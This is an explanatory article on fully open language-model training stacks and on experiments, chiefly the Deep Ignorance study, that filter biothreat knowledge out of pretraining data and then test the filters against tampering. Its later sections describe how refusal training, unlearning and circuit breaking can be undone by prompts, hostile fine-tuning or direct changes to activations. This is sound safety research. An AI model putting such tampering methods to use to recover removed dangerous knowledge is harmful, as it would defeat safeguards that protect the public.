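# Fully open training stacks and experiments that filter biothreat knowledge out of pretraining data

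## What is a fully open training stack?

A fully open training stack is the complete set of materials behind a language model, published for others to use: the training data, the code that processed the data and trained the model, the settings, copies of the model saved during training, the finished model, and the code for testing it. Few developers publish all of this. Most well-known "open" models are released in finished form, with little information about their training text.

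The distinction has become important to one line of research on biological weapons. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, and a small part of that text could help somebody cause an outbreak. Data filtering means removing such documents before training, so that the model never learns what is in them. To test whether this works, researchers have to train a model on the filtered collection and compare it with one trained on the full collection. AI companies can do this in private, but other researchers need a collection they can edit and a recipe for training a model on it. Few projects supply both. Two that do are Pythia, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle.

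### How training works

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text as a series of tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A token is usually a word or part of a word. The model's predictions depend on its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts. A "12B" model has about 12 billion weights.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The weights start out random. The model processes passages from the training corpus and, at each position, assigns some probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The training program then adjusts all the weights to lower the average of −log *p*. This value is close to zero when the model gives the right token a high probability and large when it gives it a low one. Each adjustment is one step and uses one batch of passages. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues,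 2023) used batches of 1,024 passages with 2,048 tokens each, about 2.1 million tokens per step, and ran 143,000 steps, or roughly 300 billion tokens. The model learns whatever it can later recall about viruses or French grammar by predicting text about them.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point during training. Developers save checkpoints in case a run crashes, but most don't release the intermediate ones.

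Many recent models finish pretraining with an annealing phase, also called midtraining, which is a short final stretch on selected, higher-quality data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ai2 trained Olmo 3, the 2025 version of its model, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining data. The annealing phase used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% as many, chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering. Ai2 then trained the model on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on its size, to teach it to handle long documents. Any of these datasets can introduce a topic that a developer wants to exclude.

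Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Anyone else with the weights can fine-tune the model, including on material its developer deliberately left out.

### Closed models, open weights and full stacks

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) follows a common practice of sorting models by how much the developer releases. With a closed model, such as the flagship products of OpenAI and Anthropic, outsiders can send text to the company's servers and read the replies. An open-weight model has final weights that anyone can download, whether or not the data and training code are public. Outsiders can run it on their own machines, fine-tune it and examine its internals. A fully open model also comes with the data and code.

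Open weights alone can't answer some basic questions, such as whether a model did well on a test because it learned the subject or because its training data included the test questions. Ettinger and colleagues point to research on reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, in which spurious rewards improved test scores as much as genuine ones. One explanation is that the open-weight models' annealing data already contained the test, but outsiders can't check this without the data. Even the released weights may be incomplete. Alibaba, for example, published Qwen 3 32B only in its fine-tuned form, without the pretrained model it was built from.

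The Olmo 3 release shows what a full stack contains in practice.

| Part | In Olmo 3 | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The 6-trillion-token pretraining mix and the 9-trillion-token pool behind it, plus the data for later stages | Search for a topic, count the documents, delete them |
| Data-processing code | Programs for removing duplicates and mixing sources | Rebuild the corpus after an edit without changing anything else |
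| Training code and settings | Code for pretraining and for fine-tuning | Train a new model by the same recipe |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Saved copies from every stage | See when an ability appeared, or restart training partway |
| Final weights | Models with 7 and 32 billion parameters | Run, fine-tune and examine the model |
| Evaluation code | A test suite, and a tool that looks for test questions in the data | Score the original and the new model in the same way |
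| Training logs | Records of the runs | Check whether a repeat run is on course |

Even with all the parts available, the experiment is expensive. Training Olmo 3 32B, up to the first version that reasons step by step, took about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $2.75 million, excluding the research that produced the recipe. A researcher who only wants to change the annealing data can avoid most of this cost by starting from the last checkpoint before the annealing phase. That phase took about a day and a half on the same chips, or some $74,000 at the same price. But the model at that checkpoint has already been trained on the main corpus, so restarting there can show what the annealing data adds but not what a model would be like if it had never been trained on a topic. For cheaper experiments that start from the beginning, Ai2 also published a 150-billion-token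 sample of the pretraining mix.

### The argument over the word "open"

Developers have used "open source" to describe many kinds of releases. In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) proposed a checklist for classifying them. They separate two questions that people usually confuse: which parts of a model the developer released (completeness), and whether the licences let people freely use, change and share those parts (openness). EleutherAI's older model GPT-J is open by their definition, but the BigScience collaboration's BLOOM is not, because its licence restricts how people may use it.

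The framework has 17 components in three classes. Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights and documentation, including a summary of the data. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training and testing. Only Class I, "Open Science", requires the training data, the code that processed it and the intermediate checkpoints. A developer can therefore qualify for the lower two classes while keeping the whole corpus private, and nobody else could rerun the training with some documents removed. White and colleagues require an open licence for every Class I component except the datasets, which may have any licence or none. This exception is sensible because web text belongs to millions of people and no AI developer can relicense it. It also matters little for a filtering experiment, because the researcher needs the text itself.

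The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, took a different approach. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, published at the end of October 2024, does not require developers to release all their training data. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* described this as a compromise in which developers must give sufficiently detailed information about the data but can choose whether to release the full dataset. According to the OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, developers must share any data they can legally pass on and say where to get data that is public or for sale. If they cannot share data at all, as with personal information, they must describe it in enough detail that, for example, a hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

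OSI's first main argument is that data is not the equivalent of source code. Its volunteers looked at what people need to modify an AI system and concluded that the code for training and data processing was more important than the data. The second argument is that copyright and privacy rules often let a developer train on data but not redistribute it, and what counts as public domain varies by country. OSI expects that open-source AI would shrink to a tiny niche if it could only use data that everyone may share, while closed competitors trained on any data they liked. Critics answer that without the data nobody can fully reproduce a model or inspect what went into it. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) welcomed the definition but called the data requirements contentious.

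For testing data filters, the critics seem to have the better case. OSI's standard is about modifying a system, and people can mostly adapt a chatbot without the original corpus. But a filtering experiment has to find and delete particular documents, which requires the dataset itself and not just a description of it. OSI does list a similar use as legitimate, removing the nonpublic data and retraining on the rest, but whether data is public may have little to do with whether it is dangerous.

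In practice the disagreement affects Pythia and OLMo very little. When OSI's volunteers tested the definition on existing models, both passed, as did Google's T5 and two LLM360 models. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and Grok all failed because of missing parts, restrictive terms or both. OSI stresses that these results are not certifications. It is still discussing the definition. In November 2026, OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future.

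### Pythia

EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of models built for research, in 2023. Biderman and colleagues wanted to study how models change as they train and as they get bigger, and no existing set of models let them do both properly. They trained eight sizes of model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of English text that its original distributor has since withdrawn. They then trained the same eight sizes on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed, for a total of 16 models. Within each set of eight, all the models were trained on the same data in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints, 144 of them evenly spaced and the other ten from the first 512 steps.

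EleutherAI also published a tool that reconstructs exactly which text the models were trained on at each step. This is necessary because the standard models were trained on only 300 billion of the Pile's roughly 334 billion tokens, so a researcher who counts all the documents on a topic in the Pile will overcount the ones used in training.

One demonstration in the paper is close to a filtering experiment. Biderman and colleagues changed most of the gendered pronouns in the last 7% or 21% of the training data to feminine ones, then retrained the models on that portion. The resulting models scored lower on a test of gender bias. The researchers edited text rather than deleting it, and did so only for the end of training, but as in a filtering experiment, they altered the corpus, kept everything else the same, and measured the difference.

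Another result was that, from about 45% of the way through training, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more did better on tasks whose key terms were common in the corpus. Smaller models mostly showed no such link. If the link appears only above a certain size, an experiment on very small models could miss a filter's effect altogether.

Pythia is old. Its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, according to *Introducing Olmicro*, Ai2's announcement of a suite that copies Pythia's approach. This seriously limits Pythia's use in filtering experiments, because a test cannot detect the loss of knowledge that a model never had. EleutherAI's own filtering experiment, Deep Ignorance, used newly trained models. Researchers still use Pythia to study how models change during training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared about 20 checkpoints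 per model from Pythia, OLMo and LLM360, but left out the Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they performed so poorly.

### OLMo

OLMo stands for Open Language Model, and Ai2 has spelled it "Olmo" since the third version. Ai2 began the series in 2024 with a corpus called Dolma and the accompanying code, logs and checkpoints. It next released OLMo 2 as 7B and 13B models, trained on up to 5 trillion tokens according to Ai2's *Language models* page, and later added 1B and 32B models. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in 7B and 32B sizes in November 2025 and updated it to Olmo 3.1 that December.

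These models are much more capable than Pythia. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, the version that reasons step by step, scores 86.4 on MMLU, compared with 88.8 for Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model trained on about six times as many tokens. The gap is wider on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Olmo scores 57.5 and Qwen scores 67.3. Fully open models were still behind on specialist science, but they scored high enough for a test to detect the knowledge lost through filtering.

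The newest release in the line is Olmicro, from 30 November 2026, a deliberately small set of five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Pretraining used 423 billion tokens for the smallest model and 5.07 trillion for the largest, and each model then got 100 billion tokens of annealing and 100 billion of long documents. Ai2 published 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Its *Olmicro* download page says they include the full training state, so a run can resume exactly where it left off. The smallest model takes about a day to pretrain on a single machine with eight chips, and the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines. A university lab could plausibly afford to train the smallest one several times with different data. Ai2 says that even this model answers multiple-choice questions well above chance.

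Olmicro is not a direct replacement for Pythia, though. All the Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, but the larger Olmicro models were trained on far more than the smaller ones, so a difference between two Olmicro models could come from their size or from the amount of training text.

In March 2026 GeekWire reported that Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving and that Peter Clark, a founding member, would take over in the interim. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, said that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary" for a nonprofit, and that the board had to ask whether this was the best use of philanthropic money. Farhadi then went to Microsoft, and GeekWire reported that Hanna Hajishirzi, a senior author on *Olmo 3*, was going too. Hilf said that work on OLMo would continue, and so far it has. A five-year, $152 million project for open scientific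 models, backed by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, was not affected. In October 2026 Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, training code for large "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their weights for each token. But its new models have been fairly small. Olmo Hybrid, released in March, is a 7B model, and Olmicro goes up to only 2.7B. This may not hurt filtering research much, because outsiders can afford to retrain small models, and these models fall far below the compute thresholds in AI laws.

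### Other open projects

Several other groups publish comparable material. Apertus is a Swiss project with models of up to 70 billion parameters. *Represented but misread* (2026) used its 8B version because the training data is known and checkpoints exist for each stage of fine-tuning. Marin is a Stanford project. LLM360 has released several models with their checkpoints, and the largest is K2-V2, with 70 billion parameters. Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing models, makes the small SmolLM series. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that ran entirely on AMD chips. Its release includes the data mixtures and a checkpoint from every major stage.

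Two other projects are mainly about data. The Common Pile is a corpus that EleutherAI and its partners built from openly licensed and public-domain text. In DataComp for Language Models (DCLM), participants all get the same huge pool of web text and the same training recipes, and compete by choosing which documents to keep.

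## Why does testing a data filter mean training models from scratch?

If a developer deletes every document on a topic and trains a model on the rest, the model may know little about the topic for reasons other than the filter. It might have known just as little without filtering, because it was small or because the corpus barely covered the topic. A test of the filter has to determine how a model trained on the documents would differ if it had never read them.

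Call the corpus *D* and the deleted documents *S*. The effect of the filter on a test score is

score(model trained on *D*) − score(model trained on *D* without *S*),

averaged over the random choices that go into training. Normally only one of these two models exists, and somebody has to train the other.

Studying a finished model more closely won't replace training one from scratch. The model's answers show what it knows but not where it learned it, and the same fact may appear in a journal article, a news story and a set of lecture notes. It's also impossible to remove a document from a trained model, because every training step adjusts all the weights together. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that a model is a snapshot of a process, and that studying only the snapshot can't explain why a behaviour emerged.

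Comparing two existing models doesn't isolate the effect of a filter either. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the filtering experiment by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, reports several open-weight models' scores on a test of biothreat-related knowledge. Ai2's OLMo 2 7B scored 67% and Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 61%. The two models differ in size, design, training data and length of training, and any of these could explain the gap.

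To evaluate a filter, researchers train a matched pair of models that differ only in whether their pretraining data was filtered. They then test both models on the forget domain (the knowledge the filter is meant to remove) and the retain domain (the knowledge it should leave intact).

### What has to stay the same

The two models need the same architecture, tokenizer and settings, such as the batch size and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. They also need the same number of training tokens. A model trained on less text is usually worse at everything, so a filter that shortened training would seem to remove dangerous knowledge when it had only made the model weaker overall. In *Deep Ignorance*, every model had the architecture of Pythia 6.9B and trained on 550 billion tokens, 50 billion of them in the annealing phase.

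Ideally the data would also come in the same order, but deleting documents makes this hard. Training code usually joins documents end to end and cuts the result into passages of fixed length, so removing one document shifts the text that follows it. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) note in *PolyPythias* that Pythia's training code shuffles documents before packing them into passages. A new shuffle therefore changes the passages themselves as well as their order.

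In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) avoided the problem by leaving the flagged tokens in place but switching off the training signal for predicting them. The model still uses those tokens as context for later ones, however. In another version, they replaced the flagged tokens with a blank marker, which hides the content but leaves gaps in the text.

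### What to put in place of the deleted text

Filtering shrinks the corpus. The stronger filter in *Deep Ignorance* deleted 8.42% of the pretraining documents. There are three obvious ways to make up the difference and keep the token count equal.

One way to make up for the deleted documents is to repeat some of the remaining data. O'Brien and colleagues did this in pretraining, running the filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the data, or about 1.09 passes if the deleted documents were of average length. This much repetition should be almost as good as training on fresh text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models on repeated and on fresh text and found that a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half only after about four to ten passes, depending on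 how many tokens the model trained on per parameter. Their main experiments used models of up to 361 million parameters, so applying these figures to a 6.9B model is an extrapolation.

Repetition matters more when a filter removes much of the text on a subject that had little to begin with. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that training twice on a smaller set of Wikipedia text, instead of once on a larger set, did little harm, but that heavier repetition did much more harm. The harm also varied between subjects.

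The second option is to draw on a larger pool of documents. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, so that both models in each pair were trained on the same number of examples. This avoids the need to repeat documents, but the filtered model may be trained on some that the other model wasn't.

The third is to add related harmless text. For the annealing phase of one model, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the deleted documents with others that a keyword list had flagged but a second, more careful classifier had approved. This kept the share of scientific text about the same. Otherwise the filtered model would have trained on less science of every kind, and its score might have dropped for that reason alone.

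These options measure slightly different things. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, treat removing a document and replacing a data mixture as separate counterfactuals, and warn that an estimate for one does not apply to the other. Light repetition seems the cleanest way to find out what the deleted documents contributed, because it adds no new documents. A developer deciding whether to filter a real product's training data would probably learn more from a version with replacements, since that is what they would train.

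### Noise between runs

Two models trained on the same data can still differ if they use different seeds. The seed is a number that determines a model's random starting weights and the order of its training documents. If changing the seed moves a test score by two points, a two-point difference between a filtered and an unfiltered model is weak evidence that the filter had an effect.

The amount of noise depends on the test. Van der Wal and colleagues trained Pythia models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, except in two runs at the largest size whose training had visibly gone wrong for a while. But models with equal scores often got different questions right. Their agreement on individual questions was about 0.5, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

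Results also vary between seeds in larger models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared three seeds at 3 billion parameters. The average over its main tests varied by only half a point, but the measured effect of the method on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in accuracy between seeds in 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed.

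The remedy is to train several pairs of models, but few groups can afford it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) cites cost as the reason for using single runs throughout. O'Brien and colleagues also trained one model per filter setting. Each took about five days on 128 H100 chips, and the compute contract for all the project's pretraining came to $476,000.

This makes the smaller differences in *Deep Ignorance* hard to interpret. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, one filtered model scored 54.1% and the unfiltered baseline 47.1%. But the paper elsewhere gives the baseline's score as 51.9%, so most of that gap may be unrelated to filtering. The fall in biothreat knowledge is more convincing, because it appeared in all four combinations of filters the researchers compared.

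### Refusal training and unlearning

Developers can avoid training from scratch by using methods that try to remove biothreat knowledge from a finished model, but these methods start with a model that has already learned it.

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, and people can often extract it with a cleverly worded prompt or more fine-tuning. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. One such method, circuit breaking, trains the model to change its internal activity on dangerous text while keeping its activity on harmless text the same. This is meant to scramble whatever the model would need to answer a dangerous request.

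The excellent test scores that unlearning can produce often don't last. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer could consistently undo existing unlearning safeguards. They quote earlier research that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Matlin and colleagues note that unlearning can also damage related knowledge. An unlearned model is therefore a poor substitute for one that never read the documents.

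A filtered model never trains on the deleted text, so anyone who wants it to have that knowledge has to teach it. This should take more data and training than restoring knowledge that was only partly suppressed. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training needed to restore a removed ability. Measuring it fairly again requires a matched pair of filtered and unfiltered models, to show how much the unfiltered model knew.

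A classifier finds text about a subject, but it may miss other text that teaches the subject. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned basic French from bits of French in English documents. Comparing a matched pair of models measures what a particular filter achieved despite any text it missed.

### Cheaper approximations

Data attribution tries to estimate each document's influence without retraining. A standard method, the influence function, scores a document *d* for a test question *q* as

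influence(*d*, *q*) ≈ ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*d*).

L is the loss, the prediction error that training reduces. The gradient ∇L(*d*) describes how training on the document changes the model's weights, and ∇L(*q*) describes which change would improve the answer to the question. H describes the curvature of the loss and corrects for the fact that changes in some directions affect the loss more than others. The score is high when the two changes point in similar directions.

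This formula estimates the effect of giving one document slightly more or less weight. A filter deletes thousands of documents at once, and adding up their scores doesn't reliably give the combined effect. Suppose 50 documents all contain the same fact. Deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has a low score, but deleting all 50 could keep the model from learning the fact.

Yu, Wang and colleagues tested this kind of redundancy in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). They fine-tuned a 4B model on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each one. An attribution method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact had only one, but found under 10% of the right documents when each fact had 50. The researchers then changed how several attribution methods calculate and combine scores, which raised their success rates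 by 35 to 72 percentage points. Attribution is improving, but finding the right documents still doesn't show how much a model would know without them.

Retraining remains the check on these estimates, but the number of runs grows quickly. To measure the effect of deleting 50 individual examples, *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs of the smallest GPT-2. Each of 50 seeds required one run on the full data and 50 runs that each left out one example. A filter test needs only two runs per seed because it treats all the deleted documents as one group.

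Fine-tuning experiments like the one by Yu and colleagues take even less compute, and researchers can be certain where the model learned a fact. But these experiments add a few facts to a model that already has language ability and broad general knowledge. A filter removes most of a subject from all of pretraining, including the background that would make new facts about it easier to learn.

### Measuring biothreat knowledge with WMDP-Bio

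Researchers also need a test to compare the models in a matched pair. Asking for real weapons instructions would be dangerous, and small models would fail anyway, so researchers test for proxy knowledge, which is relatively harmless but close to the dangerous kind. They usually use WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has 1,273 public multiple-choice questions, each with four options, on subjects such as virology, viral vectors and the history of bioterrorism.

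The test covers only facts, so a high score doesn't show that a model could guide someone through laboratory work. An attacker who supplied the missing information might still find a low-scoring model useful.

A more basic flaw is that a model can do well on the test without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other models the answer options without the questions, and the models got between 50% and 55% right. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly, or 32% of the test.

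The researchers made two stricter versions. The "robust" version drops those 405 questions and keeps 868. This may be a little too strict, since a model could sometimes use biology knowledge to pick out the only true statement among four. The "cloze" version presents each option separately. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjust for length, and count the most probable as the model's choice. This version excludes questions that only make sense with all the options in view, which leaves 1,076.

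Filtering out biology might also remove practice with multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model and the baseline extra training on such questions. Both gained about two points on the robust version, so the gap between them probably reflects knowledge rather than familiarity with the format.

Raw scores are still awkward to compare, because a model that knows nothing should get about 25%. A better measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that the filter removed:

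share removed = (unfiltered − filtered) / (unfiltered − chance).

In an invented example, the unfiltered model scores 61% and the filtered one 49%. If chance is 25%, the filter removed (61 − 49) / (61 − 25), or one third, of the above-chance accuracy. But if both models had learned to pick the longest answer, they would score 46% without knowing any biology. With 46% as the floor, the filter removed (61 − 49) / (61 − 46), or 80%, of the accuracy above it. The stricter versions matter because the same two scores could mean that the filter removed a third of the knowledge or most of it.

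Chen and colleagues use the same measure in reverse, reporting the share of accuracy that remains after filtering. Both versions are unreliable when the unfiltered model scores barely above chance. If that model scores 29%, an error of one point in the filtered model's score changes the result by 25 percentage points. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained their baseline until it passed 50% on the full test. Rathi and Radford, whose largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, filtered out medical knowledge instead, because they couldn't afford to train models big enough for dangerous abilities to be measurable.

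## What did the Deep Ignorance experiment do and find?

Deep Ignorance tested whether filtering could keep a model from learning about biological threats, and whether the effect would withstand later attempts to teach it the subject. EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released the study in August 2025, and ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, published a revised version in 2026. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, one on the full corpus and the others on filtered versions of it. Other open studies of safety filtering at the time used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

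The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered models on tests of biothreat knowledge and about as well on general tests. They also withstood far larger amounts of hostile fine-tuning than models with earlier safeguards. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and fine-tuning that weakens the filter's effect takes few resources beyond the right data.

### The keyword list

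The researchers first needed examples of what to remove. The makers of WMDP-Bio had assembled one set of 24,453 biomedical papers containing biothreat proxy knowledge and another of 66,360 on general biology. The biothreat set includes the papers that the test's questions are based on.

The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to extract technical terms from 15,231 of the biothreat papers, leaving out words that often appear in ordinary text. In a second pass, the model dropped any term that did not indicate biological risk on its own. To remove terms too common in general biology, the researchers also required that at least 40% of a term's appearances be in the biothreat papers. The final list had 6,178 terms.

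A program then searched the corpus and flagged every document containing two or more of them. This simple text search needs no AI chips, which helps with a pretraining corpus of 410 million documents.

On a labelled set of test documents, the list flagged about 98% of those with biothreat content (its recall). But only 58% of the documents it flagged had such content (its precision), and that share fell to 44% when the researchers added web pages to the test set.

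Precision on ordinary web text is probably far lower. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama judge about 75,000 web pages that the list had flagged, and it labelled only about 8,500 (11%) as containing proxy knowledge. On that estimate, the list deletes about eight harmless web pages for every relevant one. The recall figure is also uncertain, because the list had already flagged every web page in the test set, so the test could not reveal how many relevant web pages it missed. The researchers did not measure precision or recall on the real corpus because labelling enough of it would have been too hard.

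### The classifier

A second stage can keep some of the harmless documents that would otherwise be removed. The researchers fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model often used to classify text, on 198,184 labelled documents to estimate the probability that a text contained biothreat proxy knowledge. A classifier trained only on scientific papers might miss the same facts in a lecture or a news story, so the training data included the web pages that Llama 3.3 had labelled and papers that a smaller Llama model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles.

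The classifier checks only documents that the keyword list has flagged. It processes long documents in pieces, and the filter deletes the whole document if any piece scores above 0.0105, a probability of just over 1%. The researchers set the threshold this low because they preferred deleting too much to deleting too little.

The strong filter uses only the keyword list and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter treats the pretraining data the same way but adds the classifier in the annealing phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents. EleutherAI also released a model with an "extra weak" filter, which used the classifier in both phases with a threshold of 0.5. That filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents. The paper's main results table omits this model, which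 would be the best guide to whether a much narrower filter is enough.

Filtering added little compute to training. The most compute-intensive version the paper reports, with the classifier in both phases, took 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² FLOP used to train one model. Generating the rewritten papers took about half of the filtering compute. Filtering compute depends on the size of the corpus, not the model, so it would be a smaller share of training compute for a larger model trained on the same text.

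### What the filters deleted

Most of the documents removed from the annealing data were scientific papers, typically on medicine, public health or virology. Documents removed by mistake often involved Covid-19. Random samples of what the weak filter deleted include a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. Other mistakes are harder to explain, such as the removal of a programmer's question about protecting compiled code and a French translation exercise that mentions drought monitoring. The classifier was trained only on English, which may be why it misclassified translation exercises.

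In EleutherAI's account of the project, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that they were surprised by how little harm the filtering did. They concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That seems right for the benchmarks they used, but those benchmarks are broad. A filtered model could know much less about infectious disease or public health and still have nearly the same average score across dozens of subjects. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

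### What the filtered models knew

The table gives results for the unfiltered model and four combinations of filters. "Multiple choice" (the robust version) and "cloze" are the two stricter versions of WMDP-Bio, and random guessing would score 25% on either. The "removed" columns use the above-chance measure from the previous section. The general average covers MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

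| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Removed | Cloze | Removed | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | – | 36.3% | – | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords (strong filter) | 35.4% | 42% | 24.4% | 105% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0% | 50% | 26.8% | 84% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 43% | 25.7% | 93% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
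| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 35% | 25.2% | 98% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

The strong filter removed 42% of the unfiltered model's above-chance accuracy on the multiple-choice test, calculated as (43.0 − 35.4) / (43.0 − 25). On the cloze test, it removed all of the above-chance accuracy. The cloze figure is 105% because the filtered model scored slightly below chance, as a guessing model often will.

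So only the cloze score falls to chance. With 868 questions, a multiple-choice score near 35% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 35.4% is more than six standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing. The differences between the four filters on this test are small enough to be noise, but the drop from 43.0% is too large to be explained that way.

It isn't clear whether the remaining multiple-choice accuracy comes from leftover biothreat knowledge, general biology or skill at taking tests. Even the robust version probably contains some guessable questions. On the 405 questions it leaves out, the strong filter cut accuracy from 73% to 49%. The drop means that biology knowledge had been helping, but the remaining 49% shows how much guessing can achieve.

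The cloze test is not very sensitive, although its result looks more impressive. Gemma 3 4B beat the unfiltered model by nine points on the robust multiple-choice questions, but both scored about 36% on cloze. A model could therefore score at chance on cloze and still know something about the subject. Together, the two tests show a large loss of knowledge but not complete ignorance.

Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. With the strong filter, the average general-ability score fell by half a point and the MMLU score by 1.7 points. With the weak filter, the MMLU score barely changed.

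The same set of papers supplied the filter's keywords, many of the classifier's training examples and the source material for the WMDP-Bio exam. The filter therefore probably works better on WMDP-Bio than on biothreat knowledge that those papers don't cover.

### Circuit breaking as a comparison

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which earlier work had found to be the best available method of making a finished model resist tampering. Circuit breaking adds small trainable components to several of the model's layers. Suppose that a passage originally produces internal activity *h*, a long list of numbers, and that after training it produces *h′*. For harmless text, the training keeps *h′* close to *h*. For biothreat text, it scrambles the activity by pushing *h′* to be at right angles to *h*, so that

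*h* · *h′* ≈ 0.

The researchers also tried a version with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to bring the unwanted answers back and then trains the model to resist the disturbance. The two versions performed about equally well.

Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking performed about equally, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better on cloze questions. Results were also mixed when the researchers tried to draw out hidden knowledge through prompts alone. Filtering held up better on average against computer-generated strings designed to produce correct answers, while circuit breaking held up better against prompts that contained sample questions and answers. These tests therefore give little reason to prefer filtering over circuit breaking if a developer keeps the weights private.

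### Resistance to further training

The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned each model on the biothreat papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The models protected only by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of this training. The filtered models also improved, but they were still noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end. O'Brien and colleagues say filtering was more than ten times as resistant to this training as the earlier methods, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats the comparison.

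Circuit breaking also failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text with no biothreat material. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores. This may be the more useful result in practice, because companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents and could remove a circuit-breaking safeguard by accident.

Altering a filtered model's internal activity directly, without retraining it, was surprisingly effective at raising its multiple-choice score. Its cloze score did not go up, so the researchers suspect that the attack worked through a general trick for answering multiple-choice questions.

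In a test added to the ICLR version, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 80,000 of the documents that the classifier had rated most likely to contain biothreat knowledge. These documents raised scores less than the WMDP papers did, especially on cloze. The original attack was therefore a fairly demanding test, since it used the papers that the exam came from. The researchers add that the gap would probably narrow if an attacker had everything the filter removed, not just the top-rated part. They have not released those documents.

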